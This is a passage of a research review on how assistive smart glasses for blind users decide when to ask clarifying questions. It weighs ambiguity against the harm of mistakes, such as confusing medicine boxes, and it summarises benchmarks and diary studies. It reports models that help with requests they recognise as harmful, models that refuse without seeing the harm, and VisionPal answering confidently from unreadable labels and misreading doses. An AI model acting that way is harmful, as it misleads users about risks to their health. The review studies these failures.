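In Egocentric Co-Pilot, the clarifier starts work when the language model detects high uncertainty or conflicting interpretations. The system draws up a short list of possible meanings, adds "ask" as another option and chooses the option with the highest score:

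φ* = arg max U(φ), where φ is any interpretation on the list or "ask"

The score U weighs how informative an option is against the burden of the interaction. If "ask" scores highest, the glasses ask the user a brief question, such as whether she means the game piece on the left or the one near the corner. They take the reply into account before answering or acting.

Yang and colleagues write that avoiding harmful misunderstandings matters more than speed in safety-critical settings, but they don't mention harm when they describe U. The rule would therefore treat a doubt about a chess piece the same as an equal doubt about a box of pills. The paper gives no formula for U, so a developer could include harm in it.

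A more basic difficulty is that the rule applies only when the model detects its own uncertainty. The model may produce a referential hallucination without any sign of uncertainty, so it would not ask a question.

It is also unclear whether the finished glasses can ask which object a user is pointing at. The sample question about game pieces suggests that they can. But in the paper's introduction, follow-up questions are for vague text and the ray is for pointing, as in the original clarifier. Yang and colleagues reviewed the system's failures, which included misread uses of "this", and they list explicit confirmation in ambiguous situations among the remedies for future work, so the tested version probably did little explicit confirmation.

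Egocentric Co-Pilot proposes that developers could enable the clarifier selectively "for sensitive domains such as navigation aids or daily assistance". This uses the type of activity as a rough guide to the stakes. That works fairly well for navigation, where many errors could be dangerous, but "daily assistance" covers almost everything people do with smart glasses, from low-stakes choices such as picking a juice to high-stakes ones such as picking a medicine.

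The system uses only non-destructive tools and requires confirmation before actions with side effects. It also cancels a tool call if the details don't fit the expected format, and abandons the rest of a plan if one step fails.

These precautions protect the user's data better than her physical safety. Reading out a medicine label changes nothing in any database, so it counts as non-destructive and needs no confirmation, even if the woman then swallows a tablet because of what she heard. Recording the dose afterwards would change a log, so it would require her approval, but that would come too late to stop her from taking the tablet by mistake.

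### Two medicine boxes and two juice cartons

Adding harm to the decision has a precedent. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to make an appointment. Depending on that probability and on the possible harms and benefits, it did nothing, asked the user or opened the calendar without asking.

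The same reasoning gives a simple rule for an assistant that isn't sure which object the user means. It should ask when:

p × H > c

Here p is the chance that the system's best guess is wrong, H is the harm if it acts on a wrong guess, and c is the burden of asking. The product p × H is the expected harm, which is the average harm per command if the same situation came up many times.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and no study has measured them. Suppose one short question causes 1 unit of trouble. The woman points at one of two medicine boxes, and the assistant is 80% sure which one she means, so the chance of a mistake, p, is 20%. Taking the wrong medicine would cause 1,000 units of trouble. Later she points at one of two juice cartons, and p is again 20%. Pouring orange juice instead of apple would cause 2 units.

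| Average cost in units | Medicine boxes | Juice cartons |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the best guess | 200 | 0.4 |
| Ask, and always understand the reply | 1 | 1 |
| Ask, and misunderstand 5% of replies | 51 | 1.1 |

The assistant should ask about the medicine and answer about the juice without asking. A rule based only on confidence, like the statistical thresholds in some household robots, would treat the two commands alike. With these numbers, asking about the medicine is worthwhile whenever the chance of being wrong is above 0.1%, while asking about the juice is worthwhile only when it is above 50%. With two cartons to choose from, the more likely one can't have more than a 50% chance of being wrong, so the assistant would never ask about the juice.

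The last row of the table allows for the user's reply going wrong too. If the assistant misunderstands 5% of replies and always follows what it hears, it will pick the wrong box 5% of the time. The question has reduced the risk from 20% to 5%, so the rule becomes:

(p − r) × H > c

where r is the chance of misunderstanding the reply. For the medicine, the left side is 150, and the question is still well worth asking. But the remaining expected harm is 50 units, which is far too much to ignore. In a noisy room, r might reach 20%. A single question would then achieve nothing, however high the stakes.

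Asking again can help when the user's reply, as the assistant understands it, differs from the camera's best guess. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 commands about the two medicine boxes, the camera's guess is right in 800 cases and wrong in 200. The assistant misunderstands 50 replies, 40 of them in the first group and 10 in the second, so it makes 50 mistakes if it always follows the reply. The reply differs from the camera's guess in 230 cases, which include 40 of those mistakes. If the assistant repeats the question only in those 230 cases and follows the second reply, the total falls to about 22.

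That calculation assumes that one misheard reply doesn't make another more likely. It also assumes that the woman knows the answer. If the assistant asks, "Do you mean the painkiller?", she will say yes, because she has a headache and believes she is holding the painkiller. The assistant can hear her perfectly and still become more confident about the wrong box, and asking again will get the same answer. It should ask about something she can feel, such as whether she means the box in her hand or the one on the table.

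The assistant also needs a rough estimate of the harm a wrong guess could do before it knows what the object is. If the user might be pointing at either a tin of mints or a box of tablets, it would be safer to assume the level of harm for the tablets, even if the mints are more likely. The harm also depends on the user. Confusing orange juice with apple juice is usually harmless, but grapefruit juice interacts with some blood-pressure tablets, so the wrong carton could matter for this woman.

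Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more general version of the rule in *Value of Information*. For each possible question, a language model predicts the likely replies and estimates how much hearing them would improve its final choice on average. It asks the best question if this improvement is greater than the penalty for asking, and otherwise it acts. In the medicine example with misheard replies, the improvement is 150 units.

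The researchers set the same penalty per question for guessing an animal in a game and diagnosing a disease, but made a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct guess. In one diagnosis example, their method kept asking questions for several rounds after a rule based only on confidence had stopped. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 test conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives to each task.

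The method did worse when the penalty for asking a question was very high. At the highest penalty in one test, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. The models' probability estimates were also less reliable for diseases than for animals, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to be more careful when the stakes are high. Dong and colleagues also give every question the same penalty, although a tenth question is surely more annoying than a first. Their experiments used text and a fixed set of questions, so they don't show how well a model could estimate its uncertainty about what someone is pointing at.

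In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an assistant likewise asks only when it expects the reply to reduce its uncertainty and help it use its tools. In the main example, it asks after missing information causes a tool call to fail. Identifying the wrong medicine box does not cause such a failure, because the software can look up the wrong medicine and get a valid result.

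### What the tests of Egocentric Co-Pilot measured

Yang and colleagues recorded how their glasses, several commercial devices and a human assistant responded to the same requests. Four people with experience of AI assistants then rated the recordings without knowing which system they came from. On a five-point scale for understanding and carrying out the request, Egocentric Co-Pilot averaged 4.70 and the human 4.92. (The chart in the same paper gives 4.68 and 4.90.)

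The requests were for low-risk help, such as weather information, simple planning and board game advice. The raters didn't have to answer the assistant's questions themselves, so their scores are weak evidence of how tiresome those questions would be in daily life.

One of the recorded requests was "What's the weather like today?" Egocentric Co-Pilot and the human assistant both asked where the user was. Three commercial devices gave the weather for the wrong place, but four others, including Ray-Ban Meta glasses and Apple Vision Pro, gave the local weather without asking. Asking was better than guessing wrong, but using the device's location was better still. Similarly, an assistant unsure about a medicine could try the barcode or a record of earlier doses before asking the user.

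None of this tests selective enablement. To measure each part's contribution, the researchers removed the memory features, the extra training and the speech transcripts in turn, but they never removed the clarifier. They also didn't compare a version that always asked with one that asked only in sensitive domains. The results therefore don't show how much the questions contributed to the good ratings, or whether limiting them would have reduced errors or annoyance.

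Yang and colleagues include people with low vision among the possible beneficiaries at the start of their paper, but they acknowledge that they left out high-stakes situations and the needs of people with disabilities. Navigation would be especially demanding for the prototype, which needs a stable internet connection and has a battery that lasts for about 20 minutes of continuous streaming. Any clarifying question would also add to the delay while the user was walking.

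Researchers could test this directly and safely by having blind participants choose between similar medicine boxes filled with sweets, and between juice cartons. Participants could use three versions of the assistant: one that never asks clarifying questions, one that always asks, and one that asks depending on the stakes. The researchers could count the wrong choices and the questions, and measure how long each version took.

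### Always asking and rarely asking

*AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* describes the main challenge for such devices as "calibrated autonomy", which includes avoiding both unsafe behaviour and inappropriate interruptions. An assistant that always asks gives up that balance, but has the great advantage of not needing to detect its own mistakes, which the pointing tests suggest models often fail to do. For the medicine boxes, the example rule amounts to always asking, since no model in those tests is close to being right 99.9% of the time.

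Blind users also have fewer ways to make a command clear at the start. Yang and colleagues discuss some alternatives to clarifying questions, such as showing the user a camera preview or having her say "the second bottle from the left", but reject them as too much work for the user. A blind user can't check a preview, and she can describe a bottle's position only if she has felt the row or remembers it.

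People may even like being asked. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of people using a language model, those who answered clarifying questions felt better understood, were more satisfied, and felt less need to double-check the response. But the response's usefulness rating was not statistically significantly higher, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 5.4 without questions. After telling the assistant which box she means, the woman with the tablets might therefore not check the braille label, even if the assistant misheard her.

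The main argument for rarely asking clarifying questions is that answering them takes time and effort. Eight legally blind people who tried *Audo-Sight* (2026), an assistant that describes the user's surroundings, gave speed as a large reason for their preferences. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a diary study with blind and low-vision people, many participants avoided starting a chat with the app because they thought prompting it several times or speaking to it in public would be too slow and awkward for some non-critical information.

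Questions can also intrude on privacy. Dong and colleagues warn that an assistant may have to ask for sensitive details, such as medical symptoms, and argue that users should be free to decline. This is a particular problem for glasses that talk, because the woman may not want to say in a crowded shop when she last took her blood-pressure tablets. If the glasses ask her to confirm every object she picks up, she will probably start saying yes without listening, which would make the questions useless when they matter.

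The two cases mostly concern different commands, so they conflict less than they seem to. The complaints about slow conversations are about everyday information, while the argument for always asking is strongest for things like medicine. An assistant that decides when to ask based on the stakes of each command could satisfy both better than a switch for "daily assistance". It would need a way to estimate those stakes, which Yang and colleagues don't provide.

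The assistant could often avoid the question by giving an answer that covers both possibilities. Horvitz recommends that a program do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week. Smart glasses could do the same by saying, "The box in your hand is blood-pressure tablets, and the one on the table is a painkiller." That takes a few seconds, needs no reply that the assistant could mishear, and tells the woman that she is holding the wrong box. This works only if the assistant can read both labels, so when one is blurred or covered, it should still ask her to move the box.

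## Whether models notice an ambiguous question or a dangerous one

An assistant that asks clarifying questions selectively has to judge whether each request could mean more than one thing and how much harm a wrong guess could do. These judgements supply the p and the H of the expected-harm rule. The woman who asks "Can I take this now?" will be asked which box she means only if the model notices both that "this" could be either box and that a mistake could make her swallow the wrong tablet. Researchers have mostly tested the two abilities separately. The best current models notice many hidden dangers. The models with published scores for ambiguity are older and rarely ask for clarification unless trained or instructed to.

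### Spotting more than one possible "this"

*Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions* (Chen, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studies questions whose words could refer to more than one part of a picture, which it calls focus ambiguity. In one hypothetical but plausible example, a blind person asks about a cleaning product, is given an answer about the wrong one, and washes the dishes with window cleaner.

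The dataset has 5,500 questions, of which 2,437 are ambiguous. For most questions, crowd workers looked at a photograph with objects and their parts already outlined. They wrote a question, or took one that GPT-4o suggested, and then clicked on every outline it could refer to. A question counted as ambiguous if they clicked more than one. Another 330 questions come from older collections, including VizWiz, and for these the researchers drew the outlines by hand without looking at the known answers. Ambiguous questions had a median of three possible regions.

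The outlines show what a question is about, which may not be where the answer is. For "What is above the mirror?", the annotators outlined the mirror. If there are two mirrors, the assistant has to determine which one the user means before it can answer.

When sighted people wrote the questions, the ambiguity usually came from several objects of the same kind, such as two mirrors. Of the 74 ambiguous questions in VizWiz, which come from blind people, 66 involved objects of different kinds, typically because the person had asked something like "What is this?" A model that checks only for duplicates would miss most of the VizWiz cases.

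Four models were given a definition of ambiguity and told to label each question "ambiguous" or "unambiguous". GPT-4o did best, with 69.6% correct when told to think step by step. Always answering "unambiguous" would get about 56%. GPT-4o's accuracy and the share of questions it called ambiguous imply that it caught roughly three quarters of the ambiguous questions and wrongly flagged about a third of the clear ones. With the simplest instructions, Molmo-7B called 99.5% of the questions ambiguous, so its labels were useless for telling ambiguous questions from clear ones.

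In another task, models had to outline every region the question could refer to, which an assistant must be able to do to offer the user a choice. The best system scored 24.3 out of 100 on a standard measure of how well the outlines match the correct ones. GLaMM, a model built to find things in pictures, drew only one outline each time, however many candidates there were. These models are now old, and newer ones probably do better on both tasks.

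### Teaching a model to ask

Even a model that can label a question as ambiguous may answer it anyway. *AQuA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) tested this with 3,600 questions in four equal groups. Depending on the group, the model should answer directly, work out what an obvious "this" refers to, list two or three possibilities, or ask for clarification because the picture is crowded. GPT-5 asked for clarification in only 0.8% of the cases that called for it, and in 4.8% when the researchers explained the four options. With the same explanation, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 0.9% to 30.1%. Two much smaller models that the researchers trained for the task asked in 78% and 86% of these cases, so training seems to matter more here than size.

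Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, similarly attribute the reluctance to developers training models mainly to answer. Their benchmark, ClearVQA, covers three types of ambiguity. The words may fit several objects, the user's purpose may be unclear, or a misspelling may change the meaning, as when someone types "bush" for "bus". The researchers started from clear questions with known answers and had GPT-4 make them ambiguous, so they always knew what the imaginary user wanted.

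A good clarifying question names one plausible meaning and lets the user answer yes or no. For example, a user asks of a picture, "What are these little things called?" A good reply is "Are you referring to the stationery in those cylindrical containers?" A bad reply asks whether the user means the two computers, which are not little. Jian and colleagues also mark down vague replies that ask for more detail, because the user then has to work out what to add. A blind user might not know what detail would help.

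The training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from sample conversations in which an ambiguous question leads to a clarifying question, a reply and an answer, and from clear questions with direct answers. Direct preference optimization then uses pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely than the other. The preferred response is a clarifying question if the user's question is ambiguous and an answer if it is clear. For clear questions, the rejected response is a needless "Are you referring to...?"

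After both training stages, Ask-LLaVA-13B, the larger of two models, scored 37.9 out of 100 on the ambiguous questions, up from 31.9. When the trained model had to answer without asking anything, it scored 31.6, so the gain came from its clarifying questions and the replies. GPT-4 played the user and replied only yes or no. On 400 ambiguous questions written by people, asking for clarification raised the score from 35.3 to 39.7.

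The gains are modest partly because the model often failed to ask for clarification. In an equal mix of ambiguous and clear questions, it asked for clarification on about 54% of the ambiguous ones. When it asked, the original question was ambiguous 94% of the time, which implies that it asked needlessly on about 3.5% of the clear ones. GPT-4o asked on about 44% of the ambiguous questions and, by the same arithmetic, 18.5% of the clear ones.

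In everyday use, ambiguous questions would be much less common than clear ones. Chen and colleagues found only 165 ambiguous questions among 4,440 from the older collections, or just under 4%. At that rate, 1,000 questions would include about 37 ambiguous ones. Ask-LLaVA-13B would ask for clarification on about 20 of them and ask 34 needless questions. GPT-4o would catch 16 and ask about 180 needless questions. One needless question in every 30 requests is probably bearable, but one in every five or six would soon annoy people. People wearing smart glasses say "this" a lot, so their share of ambiguous requests may well be higher than 4%.

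Developers can make a model ask for clarification more often, but it then also asks more often about clear questions. *AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's internal activity when it acknowledged an ambiguity with its activity when it settled on one meaning, then added the average difference to the model's activity while it was writing a response. Combined with an instruction to ask or to list the possible meanings, this made three small models do one or the other for 86.4% of ambiguous questions, but also for 66.3% of clear ones. *AmbiSteer* then trained a simple classifier to predict whether each question was ambiguous, and used it to decide whether to encourage or suppress asking. The rates fell to 73.6% and 17.0%, and the share of questions handled appropriately rose from 59% to 77%.

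On the ClearVQA questions, most of the remaining errors coincided with a wrong prediction by the classifier, which was right only 77.2% of the time. It is therefore easier to get a model to ask a question than to get it to notice when it should. Some of these errors may be sensible responses, though, because Riedler and colleagues found that a fair number of ClearVQA's supposedly ambiguous questions weren't ambiguous.

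An assistant that lists the possibilities doesn't need the user to clarify, but it has to get each one right. The researchers checked the facts in responses to 50 ambiguous questions from AQuA. Depending on the model, 26 to 31 responses listed the possibilities and described them correctly, while 9 to 16 listed them but got something wrong. An assistant that names both medicine boxes but swaps their labels would be worse than one that asks which box the user means.

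None of this covers cases like the tablet the woman took at breakfast, where the picture and the wording are both clear but the answer depends on something outside them. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) addresses these cases with open-ended questions instead of ClearVQA's yes-or-no ones. For her, "When did you last take one?" is a much better question than a series of guesses about the time.

### Working out the goal from context

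People often work out what someone means without asking, and an assistant that could do the same would save its user a lot of talking. Jang and Kim asked people how they would respond to questions in which "this" obviously referred to one thing. In 48 of 50 cases, a majority chose to answer directly.

But which object is "obvious" depends on who took the picture. AQuA's software scores each object by its size and its closeness to the centre, with size making up 70% of the score. If exactly one object scores above 0.6, the software treats it as the likely meaning of "this". This rule works when photographers can see what they are framing. When a blind user's camera is a little off, the largest object near the centre may be the wrong one, and a model trained on this rule could learn the same tendency that produces referential hallucinations.

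*Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives the model much more information. Its benchmark, WAGIBench, has 3,477 recordings, totaling 29 hours, from 348 people who followed scripts while wearing Meta's research glasses. In one script, the wearer puts an item in a recycling bin while another is still in front of them, and the goal is to look up whether the second item is recyclable. Besides video and sound, the model receives invented phone data, such as a calendar and messages, and descriptions of up to five earlier recordings of the same person.

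The researchers tested whether models could choose the wearer's goal from four options and whether they could state it without options. On a set of multiple-choice questions with similar options, people got 93% right and the best model 84%. Without options, the best model, GPT-4.1, averaged 0.55 on a scale where a relevant goal scores 1 and a borderline one 0.5. The paper describes this as producing relevant goals 55% of the time, which slightly overstates the result because borderline goals earned half marks.

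Adding a relevant source of context to the video improved the stated goals by as much as 30%. Sound helped the most, while phone data and history helped less because the models had trouble picking out the relevant entries.

If the glasses recorded the woman taking her tablet at breakfast, the assistant could answer her question at once. If they didn't, she may still have taken it before she put the glasses on, so the assistant should ask her.

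It is hard to know how well these results carry over to blind users. The scripts use cues such as looking at an empty box, and the published demographics cover gender and ethnicity but not disability. About two thirds of the goals are searches, so a wrong guess usually wastes only a few seconds. An assistant with a 55% score shouldn't act on its guess about medicine, but it could phrase the guess as a question, such as "Do you want to know if you can take another one today?" If the guess is right, the woman only has to say yes.

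### Recognising harm and refusing to help

To judge the stakes, an assistant must recognise that an answer could hurt someone. *Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with STOU, a benchmark of 2,902 spoken requests paired with short clips from head-worn cameras. Every request is harmful by design; language models wrote most of them and people wrote 393. The benchmark groups the requests by who would be harmed: the wearer, someone in view, a specific person outside the view, or nobody identifiable.

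A response counted as safe if the model refused, warned the user, or offered a safer alternative. Everything else counted as unsafe. When models replied in speech, the unsafe rate ranged from 46.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live to 86.9% for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. The range was wider for text replies because Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which the researchers tested only in text, gave unsafe responses to 15.9% of requests.

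| Unsafe responses | Wearer | Person in view | Person elsewhere | Unspecified | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (speech) | 50.1% | 42.2% | 43.3% | 53.1% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B (speech) | 88.2% | 86.8% | 84.7% | 88.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (text) | 56.0% | 57.1% | 54.5% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B (text) | 62.9% | 50.7% | 47.8% | 59.1% | 54.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (text) | 17.7% | 10.6% | 16.5% | 22.4% | 15.9% |

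Models tended to do worse when the wearer or an unspecified person was at risk, though Gemini 3 Flash was about equally unsafe for the wearer and for people in view.

Han and colleagues separately measured whether models recognized harm. They showed nine of the models the same requests and asked what the user intended to do and whether anyone could come to harm. A model earned one point for naming the person at risk, two for explaining how the harm would happen and two for stating the consequence. They counted a model as understanding the request if it got the intended action right and scored at least three of the five points.

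The gap between wearers and other people is much wider on this measure. Gemini 3 Flash understood 84.4% of requests that endangered someone in view and only 46.8% of those that endangered the wearer. Muse Spark 1.2 understood 92.4% and 65.0%, respectively. When models missed a danger to the wearer, they most often judged the request entirely harmless.

The researchers suggest that models may treat a risk to the user as the user's own choice. That view has some merit, because adults take risks all the time and blind adults already get plenty of unwanted protection. But the woman with the tablets doesn't know that she is holding the wrong box and would take a second dose of blood-pressure medicine by mistake, so respecting her choice means telling her.

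Recognising harm also didn't reliably stop a model from helping. Across the nine models, about half of the requests whose harm a model recognised still got an unsafe response, compared with about three quarters of the rest. Gemini 3 Flash recognised the harm and helped anyway in 35.6% of all cases, while Muse Spark 1.2 refused without correctly identifying the harm in 11.2%. A refusal rate alone would therefore be a poor guide to whether a model can estimate stakes.

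STOU is only indirectly relevant to vague commands from people who mean no harm. Its requests usually contain some hint of the harm, and many call for a refusal. The woman's question contains no such hint, and she needs a warning or a clarifying question.

### Innocent questions with a hidden danger

Two other benchmarks come closer to her situation. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,013 everyday questions with photographs, some dangerous and some safe. In the dangerous ones, the words alone don't reveal the risk. For example, someone who can't sleep has heard that a medicine makes people drowsy and asks whether to take three, but the photograph shows ibuprofen, a painkiller.

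A response to a dangerous question counted as correct only if it identified and explained the risk, so a bare refusal failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the 18 models, did this for 57.2% of the dangerous questions, and the average was about 31%. Most models answered more than 95% of the safe questions without refusing, so refusing too often was not the main problem. That score doesn't measure how often they added pointless warnings, which a user would have to listen to if the device spoke its answers.

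Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best have since improved a great deal. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 newer models on 195 conversations in which the danger depends on something that happened earlier. In one, the user prepares raw chicken on a board and later wants to use the same board, now empty, for a tomato salad, with no mention of washing it. The woman's question is similar, because the tablet taken at breakfast makes another one unsafe.

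Claude Opus 5.5 handled 92.7% of the conversations safely, GPT-6 Sol 92.5%, Claude Sonnet 5 55.0%, and the standard Qwen3-VL-8B 2.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 was also the judge, which could have favoured it a little, although the researchers checked its judgments against people's. Qwen's family of small models could learn to follow a pointing finger fairly well, but that training evidently doesn't teach them to recognise what could go wrong. Developers who run a small model on a phone or glasses to save time or protect privacy may lose most of the ability to recognise such risks.

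Part of the difficulty is recognizing what is in the picture. When Deng and colleagues replaced the pictures with descriptions written by people, 14 of the 16 models became safer, and one gained 30.6 points. A model may be able to state that raw chicken contaminates a cutting board and still fail to identify the board in a picture. The benchmark's pictures are mostly good photographs from the web, so a blurred box at the edge of the frame would presumably be harder to recognize.

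### How each error affects the decision to ask

Rough estimates are good enough for deciding whether to ask about medicine. In the earlier example with two medicine boxes, the expected harm was 200 times the burden of asking, so an assistant could underestimate either the chance of harm or its severity by a factor of almost 200 and still decide to ask.

Models often miss the ambiguity or the danger entirely. If a model misses the ambiguity, its estimate of p is zero, so its estimate of p × H is also zero, however dangerous the tablets are. If it misses the danger, its estimate of H is close to zero, and it answers with its best guess, as it would for juice, even when it has detected the ambiguity. Qwen3-VL-8B has both problems. In the tests by Riedler and colleagues, it almost never asked for clarification without special instructions, and it missed nearly all the dangers in DailySafe.

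An assistant that asks for clarification only when it detects both ambiguity and danger can fail to ask because it missed either one. If it detects 75% of ambiguous requests and 90% of dangerous ones, and the errors are independent, it will ask in 67.5% of the cases where it should (0.75 × 0.9).

A missed ambiguity is the easier error to guard against. The developer can set p to at least the model's error rate in pointing tests, instead of relying on the model to judge whether a request is clear. With a minimum of 20%, the assistant would ask about the medicine every time, but still not about the juice. Considering the stakes would also screen out most false alarms about ambiguity, since a needless doubt about juice wouldn't justify a question either.

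A missed danger is harder to guard against. The assistant could ask about every ambiguous request, but that would bring back the needless questions. A better precaution, as with the mints and the tablets, is for the assistant to base its caution on the most harmful thing in view, which it can do without knowing which box the woman means. If it can't read a label at all, it should decline to identify the box.

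That check still relies on the camera. If the blood-pressure tablets are out of frame and only the painkiller is visible, the model will detect one box and classify the question as clear and the answer as fairly safe. One bad picture therefore makes the model miss both the ambiguity and the danger, and the device confidently tells the woman yes.

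## Diary studies of blind users with medicines, food and household objects

Benchmarks measure how often a model gets a prepared question wrong. Two diary studies from 2026 come closer to showing what blind people photograph at home, what they ask about it, and whether they notice a false answer. In both studies, the assistant usually gave people useful information, but it also made mistakes that were hard to catch, especially with small print. Most of the reported mistakes came from misreading the picture, so asking users which object they meant would have prevented few of them.

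### What VisionPal got right and wrong

For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, 20 blind and low-vision people used an app called VisionPal for two weeks in late 2024. It worked much like Seeing AI, Microsoft's app for describing photographs. The user took a picture, heard a one-sentence description from GPT-4o and could then ask questions about it. Afterwards, the user completed a short survey about what they had wanted to know and how much they trusted the answer. The participants made 551 entries and asked questions in 375 of them.

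Describing the most obvious thing in a picture in one sentence is easy, and the researchers found nothing false in 91.8% of VisionPal's first descriptions. Participants then asked 549 questions that could be answered from their photographs, and VisionPal got only 56.6% of them fully right. The table also includes answers that were incomplete but contained nothing false.

| | All 549 questions | 156 questions about text or graphics |
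|---|---|---|
| Fully or partly correct, nothing false | 63.0% | 41.0% |
| Partly or wholly false | 22.2% | 34.6% |
| Declined | 10.8% | 17.9% |
| Ignored, or technical failure | 4.0% | 6.4% |

More than a quarter of the answers (122 of 468) contained something false, not counting the declined and failed questions. The table also leaves out 77 questions participants asked that couldn't be answered from their photographs, for example because the picture was too blurred. The researchers noticed that VisionPal answered confidently even when text was unreadable, so the true share of false answers may have been higher.

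Users most often asked VisionPal to read text, and this was also its least reliable task. It got cooking times, temperatures and portion sizes wrong, and it misread medicine doses, such as saying 100 mg instead of 200 mg. Both are ordinary doses, so such an answer would not sound wrong to a listener. VisionPal also did badly on questions about where something was, giving false information in 31.8% of its answers, although there were only about 20 of these questions. It did best on visible qualities such as colour, answering 77.1% of those questions correctly.

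One participant wanted to know if some cheese was still fresh and asked VisionPal, "Is there any blue mold on the cheese?" VisionPal replied that none was visible, but a friend nearby looked and saw some.

That was a near miss at most. The researchers had rightly told participants not to make critical decisions based only on the app, so the study can't show how often people would otherwise have acted on a wrong answer.

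### Misread pictures and misread requests

The researchers recorded whether each answer was true, but not what caused the errors. Judging by the examples they describe, the main cause was misread pictures. The participant with the cheese had named the object and said what to look for, but the model missed the mould. VisionPal also misread an aeroplane seat number, which caused confusion during boarding, and gave the wrong position for a button on a car stereo. The user's request was clear in each case, so a clarifying question such as "Do you mean the cheese?" would not have corrected the answer.

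VisionPal responded to only four questions with unrelated information, the clearest sign of a misread request. More often, its answer was true but not much use because it didn't match the user's goal. One participant complained that getting all the information felt "like pulling teeth". In the survey by Garg and colleagues, the most frequent problem with product descriptions was that they were accurate but left out something critical, such as what kind of beans were in the tin.

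Wrong referents were probably rare because people tended to photograph one thing and name it in their question, as in "Is my sausage well-cooked?" When smart glasses capture a whole table and the user says "this", neither the image nor the question identifies the object, so these results don't make misunderstood pointing less of a concern.

It can also be hard to tell whether an app has read the wrong item or misread the right one. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 blind people about errors in such apps. One, who worked at a school, had asked Be My AI for the extension of their office phone. They rang the number it gave to check and reached the school counsellor. The app may have misread a digit or picked out someone else's number, and the user had no way of knowing which.

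### High trust and an old model

On average, VisionPal's users rated its trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 4.13. Only 26 of the 446 completed entries had one of the two lowest trust ratings. These typically came from people who had found the mistake straight away, by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. The ratings therefore reflect the errors people caught more than the app's accuracy. One participant gradually stopped cross-checking the answers after a series of good ones.

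GPT-4o was a few months old when the study began, and the version in VisionPal dates from August 2024. Today's best models are much better, so GPT-4o's 22.2% error rate shouldn't be taken as theirs.

In the closest newer test, Garg and colleagues had GPT-4.1 name products, but not read doses or find mould. They also removed every photograph that showed more than one product, so the test can't show whether a model would pick the right one of two medicine boxes. GPT-4.1 is also well over a year old.

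Current models probably misread fewer doses, but it is less likely that people have become better at catching the remaining misreadings, because two boxes of the same size still feel the same.

### How people check an answer, and when the checks fail

The people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed in 2023 mostly used older apps, but they had many ways of checking the apps' output. One could tell tins of beans, corn and tomatoes apart by shaking them. Another recognised a lavender shirt by its fabric, although the app identified it as light blue. A third realised that Be My AI was inventing brands of tequila, because they knew the bar didn't sell them. People also corrected garbled text without much thought, such as "dot corn" for "dot com".

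These checks work when the user already knows something that conflicts with the answer, but they are much weaker when the wrong answer is plausible. Smell may help with spoiled food, but it won't distinguish a 100 mg tablet from a 200 mg one, and neither touch nor smell is much use for an object across the room.

Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, measured how well such checks work. They brought 15 grocery items, including tins, bottles and bags of crisps, to the homes of 12 blind and low-vision people. Participants picked up an item, photographed it with a recognition app and heard a label. They then said whether the label was right and how sure they were. Each participant went through all the items twice.

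The app was right about 76% of the time, and participants caught an average of 49% of its errors. They had little trouble when it confused diced tomatoes with chicken broth, because broth moves differently in the container. Coca-Cola and Diet Coke were much harder to tell apart. When participants accepted a wrong label, they were certain or very certain 84% of the time, nearly as often as when they accepted a correct one (90%). Practice didn't help them find more errors. In the second round they decided in about four seconds instead of seven and caught 46% of the errors, which was not significantly different from 51% in the first.

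Most participants nevertheless said that spotting errors wasn't difficult. This is understandable, since nobody told them about the ones they had missed.

The app in that experiment was a small image classifier, now very outdated. Unlike many conversational assistants, it said "Don't know" when its confidence was below a limit or spread over too many possible items. It asked for nothing more, so participants had to decide what to do next. In more than half of the 216 cases, they sensibly turned the object to show another side. However, the app still gave many wrong labels when its confidence was above the limit.

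Taking another photograph can expose a mistake caused by blur or a bad angle, but it is less useful when a model consistently confuses two things. A participant in the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues said she would ask about colours a couple of times and look for the same response, particularly with black, grey and navy. Matching answers are reassuring, but the model could misidentify navy the same way each time.

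Comparing two similar objects is often better. One participant in Hong and Kacorri's experiment realised something was wrong when the app called two different cans of sparkling water "apricot". The woman with the tablets could do the same by showing the assistant each box separately. If it calls both boxes the painkiller, she will know that at least one answer is wrong, but she won't notice if it swaps the two names.

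Some people use a second app to check the first. This didn't help one person whom Alharbi and colleagues interviewed, because one app described a clock and the other a hat. Matching answers can also be wrong, since Seeing AI and Be My AI have both used OpenAI's GPT-4 models and may make the same mistake.

A sighted person is usually the best check for anything serious, and participants in the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues preferred sighted help with medicines. But the user has to suspect that she needs help, find someone available, and be willing to show them the label.

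Users may become less suspicious of answers as models improve. Suppose an assistant gives 20 wrong answers in every 100 and its user catches half of them, so 10 get through. If a newer assistant gives only 5 wrong answers but she stops checking, all 5 get through. She is still better off overall, but she would no longer catch a wrong answer about her tablets. It would make sense for her to keep checking medicines even after she stops checking yoghurt.

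### What Incident 830 documents

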